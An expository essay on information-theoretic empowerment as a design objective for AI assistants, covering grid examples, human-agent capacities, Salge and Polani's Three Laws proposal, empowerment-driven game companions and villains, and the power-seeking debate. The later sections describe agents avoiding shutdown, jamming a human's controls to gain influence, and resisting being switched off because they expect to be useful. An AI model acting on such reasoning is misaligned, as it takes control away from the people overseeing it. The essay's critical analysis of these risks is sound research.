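# Information-theoretic empowerment as a design objective for human-AI collaboration

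## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an actor's possible actions can affect what that actor later perceives. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general-purpose drive to guide simulated organisms and robots when they have no particular task. Since the mid-2010s, other researchers have used it to design artificial assistants. Such an assistant would try to increase a person's influence over their surroundings and let the person decide what to use that influence for.

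Empowerment is attractive as a design objective because the assistant need not know the person's goal. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), wanted a companion character that could support a player in any video game. Most related systems modelled the player's goals explicitly. One approach assumes the player chooses, with some error, the moves that best serve a task, and infers the task from those moves. For that, a designer has to specify in advance what each outcome is worth, and the specification may mean nothing once the rules or levels change. Instructions in ordinary language do not obviously solve this problem. Salge and Polani, in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), consider a robot ordered to do no harm. They point out that lawyers still argue over what "harm"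 covers, and that a robot's sensors differ so much from a human's that the two may be unable to share the concept.

Klyubin and colleagues started from the observation that many of the things organisms strive for, such as money, rank in a group of chimpanzees or sugar around a bacterium, give them more options. Othello strategy likewise improved sharply when players discovered mobility, the number of moves open to a player. The rule of thumb is "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and empowerment measures those options. Counting the available actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. Information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s for telephone and telegraph lines, accounts for both.

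### Bits and channels

Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair eight-sided die has 3. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. Conditional entropy, $H(X\mid Y)$, is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

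$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Mutual information is the average number of bits we learn about one variable by observing another. If a lamp is on exactly when its switch is up, and the switch is up half the time, then seeing the lamp tells us the switch's position, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the switch has no connection to the lamp, the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information depends on habits as well as on wiring. Someone who never touches a working switch sends no information through it, although they could. To measure what the wiring permits, information theory takes the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could achieve. This is the channel capacity:

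$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Here "channel" means the table of probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, which lists how likely each output is for each input, and the capacity depends on that table alone. A second difference matters more for a measure of influence. Mutual information is symmetric, so a barometer carries as much information about the coming storm as the storm carries about the barometer. Capacity has a direction, because it supposes that someone can set the input freely. Pushing a barometer's needle does not change the weather, so the capacity from needle to weather is zero. *Empowerment*, a survey of the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), makes this explicit by defining the channel through interventions, in which one sets the input from outside and records what follows, rather than through correlations in the data.

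### From actions to perceptions

To apply this to an actor in a world, Klyubin and colleagues describe a loop in discrete time steps. At time $t$ the actor has a sensor reading $S_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$. The action, together with the current condition of everything else, $R_t$, produces the next condition of the world, $R_{t+1}$, and from that comes the next reading, $S_{t+1}$. Normally the reading influences the choice of action. For the purpose of the measurement one cuts that link and imagines an actor free to carry out any sequence of actions whatever. What is left is a channel, with action sequences going in at one end and a sensor reading coming out at the other. Empowerment is its capacity:

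$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}\mid s)$$

The symbol $s$ stands for the state from which the actor starts, and $n$ is the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which influence counts. $A^n$ is a whole sequence of $n$ actions, from $A_t$ to $A_{t+n-1}$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last of them. The maximum runs over $p(a^n)$, that is, over every way of spreading probability across the possible sequences. (A later variant, effective empowerment, drops the maximum and uses the actions a human really takes.)

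The 2005 formula has no "$\mid s$" in it; Salge and colleagues give the version that depends on the state. For example, moving a switch up might turn the lamp on in one room and off in another. If a person is equally likely to be in either room and we ignore which one, they appear to have no influence on the lamp, because the two wirings cancel out in the average. Yet within each room the switch carries a full bit. An assistant would need to tell good places from bad ones, and only the state-dependent version can do that.

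Empowerment counts an actor's influence on the world only where it reaches the actor's own sensors. The companion paper *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) argues that without some such restriction there is no fact about whether two actions differ. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result for someone who looks only at the page, but different results for someone who also feels their hands. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but if the patient never perceives any consequence, directly or indirectly, the patient will never know of this control. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes what empowerment measures as the options "available and visible" to the organism.

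### Counting outcomes on a grid

In a deterministic world, every action sequence has exactly one outcome. Knowing the actions therefore removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. Empowerment is the maximum of this entropy, which is reached when all reachable outcomes are equally likely and equals $\log_2$ of the number of outcomes the actor can reach and tell apart.

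Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with a square grid. An actor has five actions, a move in each of the four directions and staying put, and its sensor reports the cell it occupies. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. In the open, one step can lead to five different cells, which makes $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. With more steps the number of reachable cells is $2n^2+2n+1$, so two steps give 13 cells and 3.70 bits. Walls lower the count:

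| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Dead end of a long corridor | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |

At the dead end the actor still has five actions, but four of them now have the same result, so the measure counts them as one.

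The two-step case in the open also shows what the maximisation does. There are 25 sequences of two actions but only 13 destinations, and five of the sequences (stay twice, or go out and come back) end where they began. An actor that picked among the 25 uniformly at random would return to its starting cell more often than to any other cell, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. Using the redundant sequences less, so that all 13 destinations are equally likely, raises it to the maximum of 3.70 bits.

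Noise reduces influence. Suppose that one time in ten, a two-way switch puts the lamp in the opposite state to the one intended. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces this channel with a disk drive that flips each stored bit with probability $f$. Its capacity is $1 - H(f)$, where $H(f)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $f$. For $f = 0.1$ that is $1 - 0.47$, or 0.53 bits. A ten per cent fault rate removes nearly half the influence because the user can never be sure on which occasions the switch failed. At $f = 0.5$ the capacity is zero. At $f = 1$ it is back to a full bit, because a switch that always does the opposite is as predictable as one that always works.

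### Scoring a state and choosing an action

Salge and Polani are firm that an empowerment-maximising actor does not choose its actions from the distribution that achieves the capacity. The distribution serves only to compute a score for the state. On the grid, an actor that did choose its actions this way would wander so as to visit all 13 cells equally often. The 2005 papers are easy to misread on this point because they describe the maximising distribution as the one an actor "should follow" to put the most information into its sensor.

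In one example from the literature, a place at the edge of a cliff may score well because jumping adds one more distinguishable outcome. The actor may stand there to have that option, but it will not jump if it could do little at the bottom except climb laboriously back. If the ground is slippery, the actor might fall without choosing to, so the best position is a little way back from the edge.

An actor usually turns empowerment scores into behaviour by greedy maximisation. For each action it could take now, it uses a model of the world to predict the next state and computes that state's empowerment, or the average over the possible next states if the outcome is uncertain. It takes the action with the highest figure, then repeats the procedure from the new state. The actor could instead score every state, find the best and plan a route there, but Salge and Polani consider this infeasible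 in general.

An actor that greedily moves towards higher empowerment has no guidance where neighbouring cells score the same. Suppose an actor with a horizon of one step is in a long corridor that opens onto a field at one end. Every interior cell of the corridor scores 1.58 bits, so from most of them the actor has no reason to go either way. Of these cells, only the last one before the opening has a higher-scoring neighbour. With a horizon of two steps, that last cell scores more than its neighbour inside the corridor (seven reachable cells against five), so the actor can find its way out from one cell further back.

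### What the designer still chooses

Empowerment doesn't require a specified goal, but someone must choose the horizon and the sensors, and these choices can change which states score highest. In the 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, an actor with a five-step horizon can reach 11 cells (counting its own) from the worst positions and 46 from the best. The high-scoring cells tend to be those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, so empowerment over a short horizon reflects a global property of the maze. This is encouraging, but it depends on the maze having a similar structure throughout. Salge and colleagues note that even something drastic just beyond the horizon has no effect on the score.

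Lengthening the horizon is a risky remedy because it can make every position score the same. With a horizon of 100 steps, the actor could reach every cell of the maze from any other, so all positions would score $\log_2 100$. Scores would also be equal if the actor's sensor recorded every action it had ever taken, since every action sequence would then count as a distinct outcome. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-knowing and all-powerful actor has no grounds for preferring one situation to another. A useful score therefore requires an actor with limits, and their survey describes how to set those limits as an open research question.

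Empowerment depends just as much on what the actor can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of an open grid and computed five-step empowerment with the box either pushable or immovable, and either perceived or not. When the actor can push and perceive the box, empowerment rises near it, from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because paths that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. When the actor can push the box but not perceive it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box blocks the actor's movement and lowers empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits, whether or not the actor perceives it.

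For anyone hoping to use empowerment in place of goals, this result is both encouraging and limiting. The measure responded sensibly to the box even though the formula has no term for it, but that response doesn't depend on whether the actor has any use for the box. The companion paper of 2005 acknowledges this with the example of an actor living in the dark, which gains empowerment from producing a flash visible to its own eyes, whether or not the flash is useful in any ordinary sense. When the actor is a human and the scorer is a machine, deciding what goes into the "sensor" amounts to deciding which of the human's effects on the world are worth counting.

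Empowerment measures also differ in whether the actor can observe between actions. The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning the actor fixes its sequence of actions in advance and reads its sensor only at the end. Because people observe as they act, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on everything observed so far and the output is the whole path of states. The closed-loop value is never smaller than the original. In the open grid, two steps have 25 distinguishable paths, which gives 4.64 bits, compared with 3.70 bits for the endpoint version. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same version.

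### Computing it

In small deterministic worlds, empowerment can be computed by counting the reachable outcomes. When outcomes are noisy, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts by giving every action sequence equal probability. It then measures how much each sequence's distribution of outcomes differs from the average over all sequences, raises the probability of the sequences that differ most, lowers the rest, and repeats until the capacity estimate stops changing. On the open grid, the estimate would start at 3.54 bits and rise towards 3.70 as the algorithm lowered the probability of sequences that lead back to the start.

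The number of action sequences makes empowerment hard to compute. Five actions make 3,125 sequences over five steps and almost ten million over ten, and greedy maximisation requires calculating a separate capacity for every possible next state. Continuous movement is even harder to handle. Without noise, the capacity can be infinite because a real number can store unlimited information, so the designer has to assume some level of noise. Salge and colleagues knew of no exact solution for the general case. Random sampling can provide estimates, but *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) reports that this takes too much computation for a robot that must decide as it moves. Faster methods treat the world as approximately linear with Gaussian noise, or train neural networks on a bound for the mutual information, as reviewed in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*.

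All of these methods also need a model of what each action leads to. An actor estimating its own empowerment can learn this model by trying actions. To estimate a human's empowerment, an assistant has to model what the human could do and what the human would perceive as a result. The channel from the human's actions to those perceptions also depends on the assistant's own next action.

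## Four channels between a human and an agent

When a human and an agent share a world, there are two sets of actions and two sets of perceptions, and either party's actions may affect either party's perceptions. That makes four channels. If $X$ is the party that acts and $Y$ the party that perceives, the capacity of each channel is

$$C_{X\to Y}(s) = \max_{p(a_X^n)} I(A_X^n; S^Y_{t+n}\mid s)$$

which is the empowerment formula with $X$'s actions and $Y$'s sensor reading. The agent's own empowerment runs from the agent's actions to the agent's later perceptions. Human empowerment runs from the human's actions to the human's later perceptions. The remaining two capacities cross from one party to the other and go by the name of transfer empowerment. Agent-to-human transfer empowerment runs from the agent's actions to the human's perceptions, and human-to-agent transfer empowerment runs from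 the human's actions to the agent's perceptions.

Agent-to-human transfer empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can affect what the human perceives, though the name may suggest an AI "empowering" its user. An agent that can lock a person's front door has a good deal of it, since it can greatly change what the person experiences. Human empowerment is closest to the everyday sense of empowering someone.

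Whichever capacity a designer picks, the agent is the one that acts to raise it, by greedy maximisation over the next state $s'$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[C_{X\to Y}(s')\mid s,a\right]$$

When $X$ is the human, the human doesn't have to cooperate or know that the agent is calculating anything. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that the maximisation used to compute the capacity doesn't predict what the human will do. They also compute the human's capacity given a particular robot policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, so the same person in the same room can have more or less empowerment depending on how the robot behaves.

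### Two switches and two lamps

Suppose a human and an agent sit in separate rooms. Each has a switch with two positions, and each room has one lamp, which only the occupant of that room can see. Over a horizon of one step, the wiring decides which of the four capacities are 1 bit and which are zero:

| Wiring | Agent to itself | Human to itself | Agent to human | Human to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
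| Each switch controls the lamp in its own room | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each switch controls the lamp in the other room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The human's switch controls both lamps and the agent's controls neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the wires crossed, the human controls only a lamp they cannot see, so the switch seems broken to them. Human-to-agent transfer empowerment is one bit, and human empowerment is zero.

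If the agent could choose the wiring to maximise its own empowerment, it would have each switch control the lamp in its own room. To maximise agent-to-human transfer, it would cross the wires. If it maximised only human empowerment, the first and third wirings would tie, even though the human controls twice as many lamps in the third. The third would also tie with the crossed wires if the agent maximised only human-to-agent transfer, even though the human couldn't perceive the effect of their own switch with the wires crossed. The agent would prefer the third wiring to both others only if it maximised the sum of human empowerment and human-to-agent transfer.

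The four quantities differ only because the parties see different things. If we replace the wall between the rooms with glass, crossing the wires no longer reduces the human's empowerment, because they can see the lamp they control. Salge and Polani note that human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment are identical whenever both parties sense everything. In their simulations, each party senses only its own position. They keep the two quantities separate so that a designer can weight them differently, and they expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer.

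The parties can also interfere with each other, which none of these wirings allows. Suppose both switches control a single lamp that both parties can see, like the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase. If the human leaves their switch alone, the agent has 1 bit of influence over the lamp. If the human flips theirs at random, the agent has none, because it can't tell whether its move will turn the lamp on or off. If the human flips theirs one time in ten, the agent has 0.53 bits, the same as with a switch that fails one time in ten. The human's influence depends on the agent's behaviour in the same way.

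To compute any of the four capacities, the agent must assume something about what the other party will do in the meantime. The original, open-loop definition handles this poorly because neither party can react to the other before the horizon. Salge and Polani say that for this reason they have not treated "true multi-agent empowerment". *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also says that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

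### A substitute for the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) gave fictional robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Salge and Polani propose that three of the four capacities could serve much of the purpose of these laws without requiring the robot to understand language.

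Human empowerment takes the place of the First Law. Whatever kills, injures or traps a person reduces what they can do, so a robot that keeps human empowerment high will avoid hurting people. It will also step in when something else is about to hurt them. In one simulation, a laser blocks a human's path, and the robot can safely stand in the beam. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands there, but the effect is pronounced only when the human is close enough to the beam to want to pass. Human empowerment is low when the robot is right next to the human, because the robot is in the way. When the robot is far away, its position doesn't affect human empowerment, so the robot has no reason to come closer.

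Human-to-agent transfer empowerment corresponds to the Second Law. It gives the robot a reason to stay where the human's actions can affect it and to respond to them reliably, so a person could learn to direct it by gesture. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is far from obeying a spoken order. The agent's own empowerment corresponds to the Third Law, since a robot that breaks down can no longer affect anything. Agent-to-human transfer empowerment corresponds to none of the laws, although game companions have used it.

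The proposal is more modest than its title suggests. Salge and Polani don't expect to reproduce the exact behaviour the laws require, and they don't offer a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots. They treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main job. They also acknowledge that a short horizon limits what the robot can protect. The robot might stop a bullet, but it would have no reason to accept a restriction now for a larger benefit later, as people do when they pass environmental laws. Their evidence comes mainly from small simulations. In *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, a 2017 interview in Quanta Magazine, Salge said the main obstacle to using a real robot was the amount of computation needed to calculate these capacities far ahead in a rich environment.

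Asimov ranked his laws, but the capacities are hard to rank because almost every action changes human empowerment slightly. A robot that put human empowerment strictly first would therefore hardly ever consider the other two. Asimov's laws have a similar problem. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on earth be destroyed. A strict reading of the First Law requires it to let the robots be destroyed. Coupled empowerment maximisation combines the capacities in a weighted sum, which would permit the scratch, but someone has to choose the weights.

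Salge and Polani suggest that a longer horizon might determine the weights. People build robots to give themselves more options, so a robot's survival and responsiveness may matter only because they raise human empowerment later. A robot that looked far enough ahead would protect itself for the human's sake, and would accept the scratch because the surviving robots could prevent many worse injuries. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require horizons too long to compute in practice.

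### The agent's own empowerment

The simplest argument for including the agent's own empowerment is that an assistant with a flat battery can't help anyone. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) make a more general argument about preparedness: an organism can't work out in advance everything that will matter to its survival, but it can keep its options open. The formula needs no separate penalty for breaking down, because an agent that has broken down has zero empowerment.

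A similar argument exists for language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) draws on earlier work by Myers and colleagues showing that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on an agent's average reward if rewards are spread uniformly over the possible states. This condition is demanding because an assistant's users want particular things, and an agent could have great influence over everything except those.

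An agent driven only by its own empowerment also has little reason to stay near people. Salge and Polani describe an experiment by Leu and colleagues in which a physical robot followed a person while trying to preserve its own empowerment. The robot stayed clear of walls and would not go through a narrow passage between it and the person. It followed the person only because the programmers had coded that behaviour by hand.

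People can reduce a robot's empowerment by being hard to predict. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two discs moving on a flat surface. The first disc could choose how sharply to turn at each of four steps, and its empowerment measured how much those choices affected its final position and velocity. They ran 625 sequences of turns ten times each from every starting point. The second disc moved in a straight line in one version, was fixed in place in another, and turned at random in a third.

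The first disc's empowerment fell substantially only when it was on course to meet the disc that turned at random. When it steered greedily towards higher empowerment, it usually ran into the disc that moved in a straight line, but it avoided the random one in all but three of the plotted runs. Collisions did no damage in this model, and an elastic bounce could even increase empowerment because the extra speed let the disc reach more places. The disc was avoiding uncertainty, and Salge and colleagues expected a robot following a human to keep its distance for the same reason.

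A better model of the human should reduce the agent's uncertainty. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down automatically when it comes too close to a person. When the robot's model allowed the person to move in any direction, the robot's empowerment was low all around them. A more accurate model of where the person was heading reduced the uncertainty, so the robot could work closer to them on the side they were moving away from. The game companion designed by Guckelsberger and colleagues had a more serious version of this problem. Its model assumed that the player acted at random and might shoot it, so the companion avoided standing anywhere the player could hit it. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion was in effect treating the player as "kind of a psychopath". The designers fixed this by adding a "trust assumption" that the player never does anything that would remove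 all of the companion's empowerment.

The trust assumption made the companion more useful by having it ignore an action the player could actually take. This is harmless in a game, but a robot that made the same assumption might ignore a person's ability to switch it off.

### The power-seeking objection

Many AI safety researchers worry that capable agents will seek power whatever their goals are, because power helps with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made part of this argument precise. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

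$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, which gives every state a value, and $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards, with $\gamma$ discounting later rewards. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent did not choose where it started. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

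Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. If the agent can instead settle in either its current state or one other, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Empowerment over one step ranks these situations in the same order, at 0 bits and 1 bit. The two measures sometimes disagree, and Turner and colleagues argue that their measure gives sensible results in some cases where empowerment does not.

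Their theorems compare how many reward functions favour each course of action. If an agent could end up permanently in any of three states, one of which is shutdown, there are six ways to assign three different rewards to those states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown in the other four. In Pac-Man, the "game over" screen has thousands of alternatives, so the agent would avoid it under a much larger share of the possible reward assignments.

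The theorems apply to perfectly optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. Seeking power also isn't always optimal for an agent with a goal. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

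An agent with a typical goal would skip the extra power in that example, but an agent that maximises its own empowerment has no other goal, so it goes wherever it has the most options. The designer has made influence its goal, so it seeks power whether or not most goals lead to power-seeking.

This affects how much recent criticism of the power-seeking argument can help. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that predictions of catastrophe require agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful to most agents. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that we learn little about any particular agent by counting reward functions, because the agent acts on its own values.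 For example, many possible people would rob an old lady, but that doesn't mean someone who helps her across the street was likely to rob her.

I think this is a good reply to an argument about agents with unknown goals, but it gives little reassurance about an agent whose known goal is its own empowerment. Such an agent has nothing like Thorstad's concern for others unless the designer adds it.

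Another of Thorstad's objections also applies differently to an empowerment maximiser. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. Counting options implies that most agents should want to enter. If they would, the danger has an easy fix; if they wouldn't, counting options is a poor guide to what they do. An empowerment maximiser would enter, provided its sensors could tell the states apart. With 1,024 states, each one step from all the others, it would have 10 bits of one-step empowerment, compared with 2.32 on an open grid. Entering might make the agent safe, but it would no longer assist anyone.

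Thorstad's point about degree carries over, since a robot that looks three steps ahead and senses only its own position isn't going to take over the world. But it can still work against the person next to it. In the staircase example, a human who flips their switch at random leaves the agent with no influence over the lamp. If the agent could jam the human's switch, its empowerment would rise to 1 bit and the human's would fall to zero. Salge and Polani's simulation with the automatic shutdown has the same conflict. The robot's empowerment begins to drop in exactly the zone around the human where the human begins to gain influence over the robot's position.

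The two parties' interests don't always conflict in this way. A robot that clears a blocked corridor to get through also clears it for everyone else. But its own empowerment gives it no reason to prefer clearing corridors to jamming switches, so that preference has to come from another term in the objective. In the game, according to Quanta Magazine, Salge and his colleagues weighted the player's empowerment somewhat more heavily than the companion's. Such a weighting discourages the agent from taking influence away from the human, but the agent will still do so when its own gain is large enough.

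Salge and Polani's conjecture suggests a cleaner solution: drop the agent's own empowerment as a goal and have it protect itself only as far as that serves the human in the long run. Even then, an agent that expected to be very useful later would have a reason to resist being switched off now. Switching the agent off is also one of the human's options, but the agent would have to weigh it against all the options it expected to provide by staying on.

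## The agent's influence on the human

In the game companion of 2016, agent-to-human transfer empowerment keeps the companion near enough to the player to be of use. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that would protect the player, support the player's goals without getting in the way, and stay alive so that it could go on doing both. Their rule, coupled empowerment maximisation, adds up three of the four capacities. With $H$ for the human player and $A$ for the companion, the companion chooses

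$$a^* = \arg\max_a\Big(0.5\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_{H\to H}(s')\big] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_{A\to H}(s'')\big] + 0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_{A\to A}(s'')\big]\Big)$$

Here $s'$ is the state when the player next moves, $s''$ is the state when the companion next moves, and the averages are over everything that might happen after action $a$. Each capacity is calculated over two of the actor's own moves. The designers found the weights by experiment and used the same ones in every test.

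The game is a small dungeon that the player must cross to reach a goal. The player moves first, then the companion, then the enemies. Any character can take a step, shoot or idle, and a shot hits only someone within range in the direction the shooter is facing. Enemies always chase or shoot the nearest character who isn't an enemy. Suppose an enemy is about to shoot a player who has one health point left, and the companion is facing the enemy. For each action it could take, the companion

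1. predicts the state after its own action and the enemies' reply, and computes the player's empowerment there;
2. goes through every move the player could make next, treating them all as equally likely, and predicts the state that follows each one;
3. computes its own empowerment and its transfer empowerment in each of those states, and averages them;
4. multiplies the three figures by their weights and adds them up.

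It then takes the action with the highest total. As an invented example, suppose that shooting the enemy leaves the player and the companion with 3 bits of empowerment each, and the companion with 1 bit of influence over the player. The weighted total is 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.6, or 2.4. If the companion idles, the player dies and has no empowerment. The transfer term is also zero because a dead player perceives nothing, so the total is just the companion's own 0.6.

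### Tests in the dungeon

In this situation, the companion shot the enemy as long as the player's empowerment had a positive weight, whatever the other two weights were and even when the enemy was no threat to the companion. But the first version did nothing for a player who still had plenty of health. In most games a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can, so a wound didn't change the player's options, and the player's death was beyond the two-step horizon.

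Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making a character's actions less reliable as its health declines. At half health, an action has its normal effect half the time and otherwise has the same result as idling. If a player's only choice is whether to step through a door, that choice is worth 1 bit at full health and 0.32 bits at half health, so a wound immediately lowers the score. The companion then protected the player from wounds as well as from death. The designers regard the change as a shortcut that a longer horizon would make unnecessary. Still, someone has to decide which number in the game counts as health, and the method was meant to avoid needing such game-specific knowledge.

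The transfer term matters most when the player leaves a room through a narrow corridor. The companion can't step sideways in the corridor, so its own empowerment is low there, and if it maximised only that, it would stay in the middle of the room. Transfer empowerment is high only where the companion could soon affect the player, so this term draws it into the corridor. With the other weights at their usual values, the companion followed the player if the transfer weight was at least 0.3, which is the value the designers chose. They call the aim "operational proximity" because an agent can sometimes affect a person from far away. A companion that can't fight but can operate terminals might help most from another room, by unlocking doors.

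Close to the player, the player's own empowerment has the opposite effect and pushes the companion away, since a companion in an adjacent cell blocks one of the player's moves. The companion settled on the cells diagonal to the player, from which it could lead or follow.

The designers added the trust assumption so that the companion would stop avoiding the player's line of fire. The assumption rules out only player actions that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero, so the companion still allows for the possibility that the player might wound it. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour, but they do not say the same about the change to health.

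In the hardest test, one enemy threatened the companion while another threatened the player. When the player would only be wounded, the companion dodged its own attacker first, letting the player be hurt, and then killed the player's attacker before it could do more harm. When the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. It did so because the player's empowerment has a weight of 0.5 and its own has a weight of 0.2. The transfer term does not affect this choice, since it is zero whichever of them dies, because the companion then has no influence over the player.

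All this evidence is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues built each scenario to test a particular duty, chose weights that worked in all of them, and described what the companion did. They left the question of whether people enjoy playing with it to later work. A master's thesis from Aalto University, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, reports a much larger test of 39,240 games on 120 maps. A search program acted as the player, accompanied by one of three versions of a coupled-empowerment character. The thesis also included a comparison with a character that acted at random, which the dungeon scenarios lacked. The version meant to be hostile lowered the player's score relative to this baseline, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. These results don't refute the idea, because the thesis used a single test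 game, with varying rules, and a simulated player.

### Does helping someone require influence over them?

The argument for the transfer term starts from the plausible claim that to help someone, you must be able to affect them. The companion doesn't know what the player will need, so it can't prepare for one particular kind of help. But if it keeps its transfer empowerment high, it should be able to help when the need arises, and the weight on the player's empowerment should make it do so.

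The claim that helping requires influence is nearly true. Exceptions include staying out of the way and help that the person never notices. For example, killing an enemy who would never have come into view earns no transfer empowerment, which depends only on effects that reach the player's sensors. A more serious problem is that the claim supports having enough influence to help, whereas the companion maximises influence. A doctor has to be able to reach the patient, but even though controlling the patient's front door and bank account would increase the doctor's transfer empowerment, it doesn't follow that the doctor should control them.

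The number of effects an agent could have is also a poor guide to how many would help. Suppose one companion can hand the player either of two tools, or nothing, while another can injure the player in eight distinguishable ways. The first has 1.58 bits of transfer empowerment and the second has 3. Swapping the labels "healed" and "wounded" on a channel's outcomes would leave its capacity unchanged. A designer could define the player's sensor so that all injuries look alike, but would then again have to list what is good and bad for the player.

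Whether the companion uses its influence to help the player depends entirely on the rest of the objective, mainly on the weight it gives to the player's empowerment.

### The same rule with the sign reversed

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, made that weight negative to create villains. They weighted the character's own empowerment at 0.5, the player's at −0.5 and the character's influence over the player at 0.1, with a horizon of three steps. The transfer weight stayed positive because a villain, too, has to be in a position to affect the player.

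In one level, lava surrounds a platform and costs a character one health point per step. When the villain could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When it could also heal, it still pushed the player in, but when the player was close to death it healed them just enough to keep them alive, with too little health to reach the platform. The villain gained empowerment from having a living player to control. When the researchers reduced the weight on the villain's own empowerment, it let the player die.

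In another level, the villain could fire turrets at the player by stepping on distant triggers. Its transfer empowerment peaked on and around the trigger for whichever turret could hit the player, and it used the right triggers as the player moved. The same term might lead a helpful companion to the right door switch. This study was also qualitative, though the lower scores in the Aalto thesis support its findings.

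Whether an agent maximises or minimises the human's empowerment doesn't cleanly separate help from harm. In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues (2016) discuss agents that make art with people, and point out that restrictions can be good for an artist. A drawing program might offer only thick brushes, or show the canvas in greyscale so that its partner practises painting in greys. They distinguish this from sabotage by whether the restriction is temporary. But an agent may struggle to work out how long a restriction should last, so they suggest that a creative partner could minimise the human's empowerment as a shortcut. They note that an agent coupled to someone else in this way "takes on some control" over them, whether the aim is support or sabotage.

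### Influence through advice

An assistant that only gives advice can't physically push a person into a hazard such as lava. Its transfer empowerment depends on what the designer includes in the human's sensor. If the sensor includes the screen, an assistant that can display any of 1,024 distinguishable messages has 10 bits of transfer empowerment, even if the person ignores every message. If the sensor covers only what happens after a message is shown, the assistant has influence only to the extent that the person acts on its advice.

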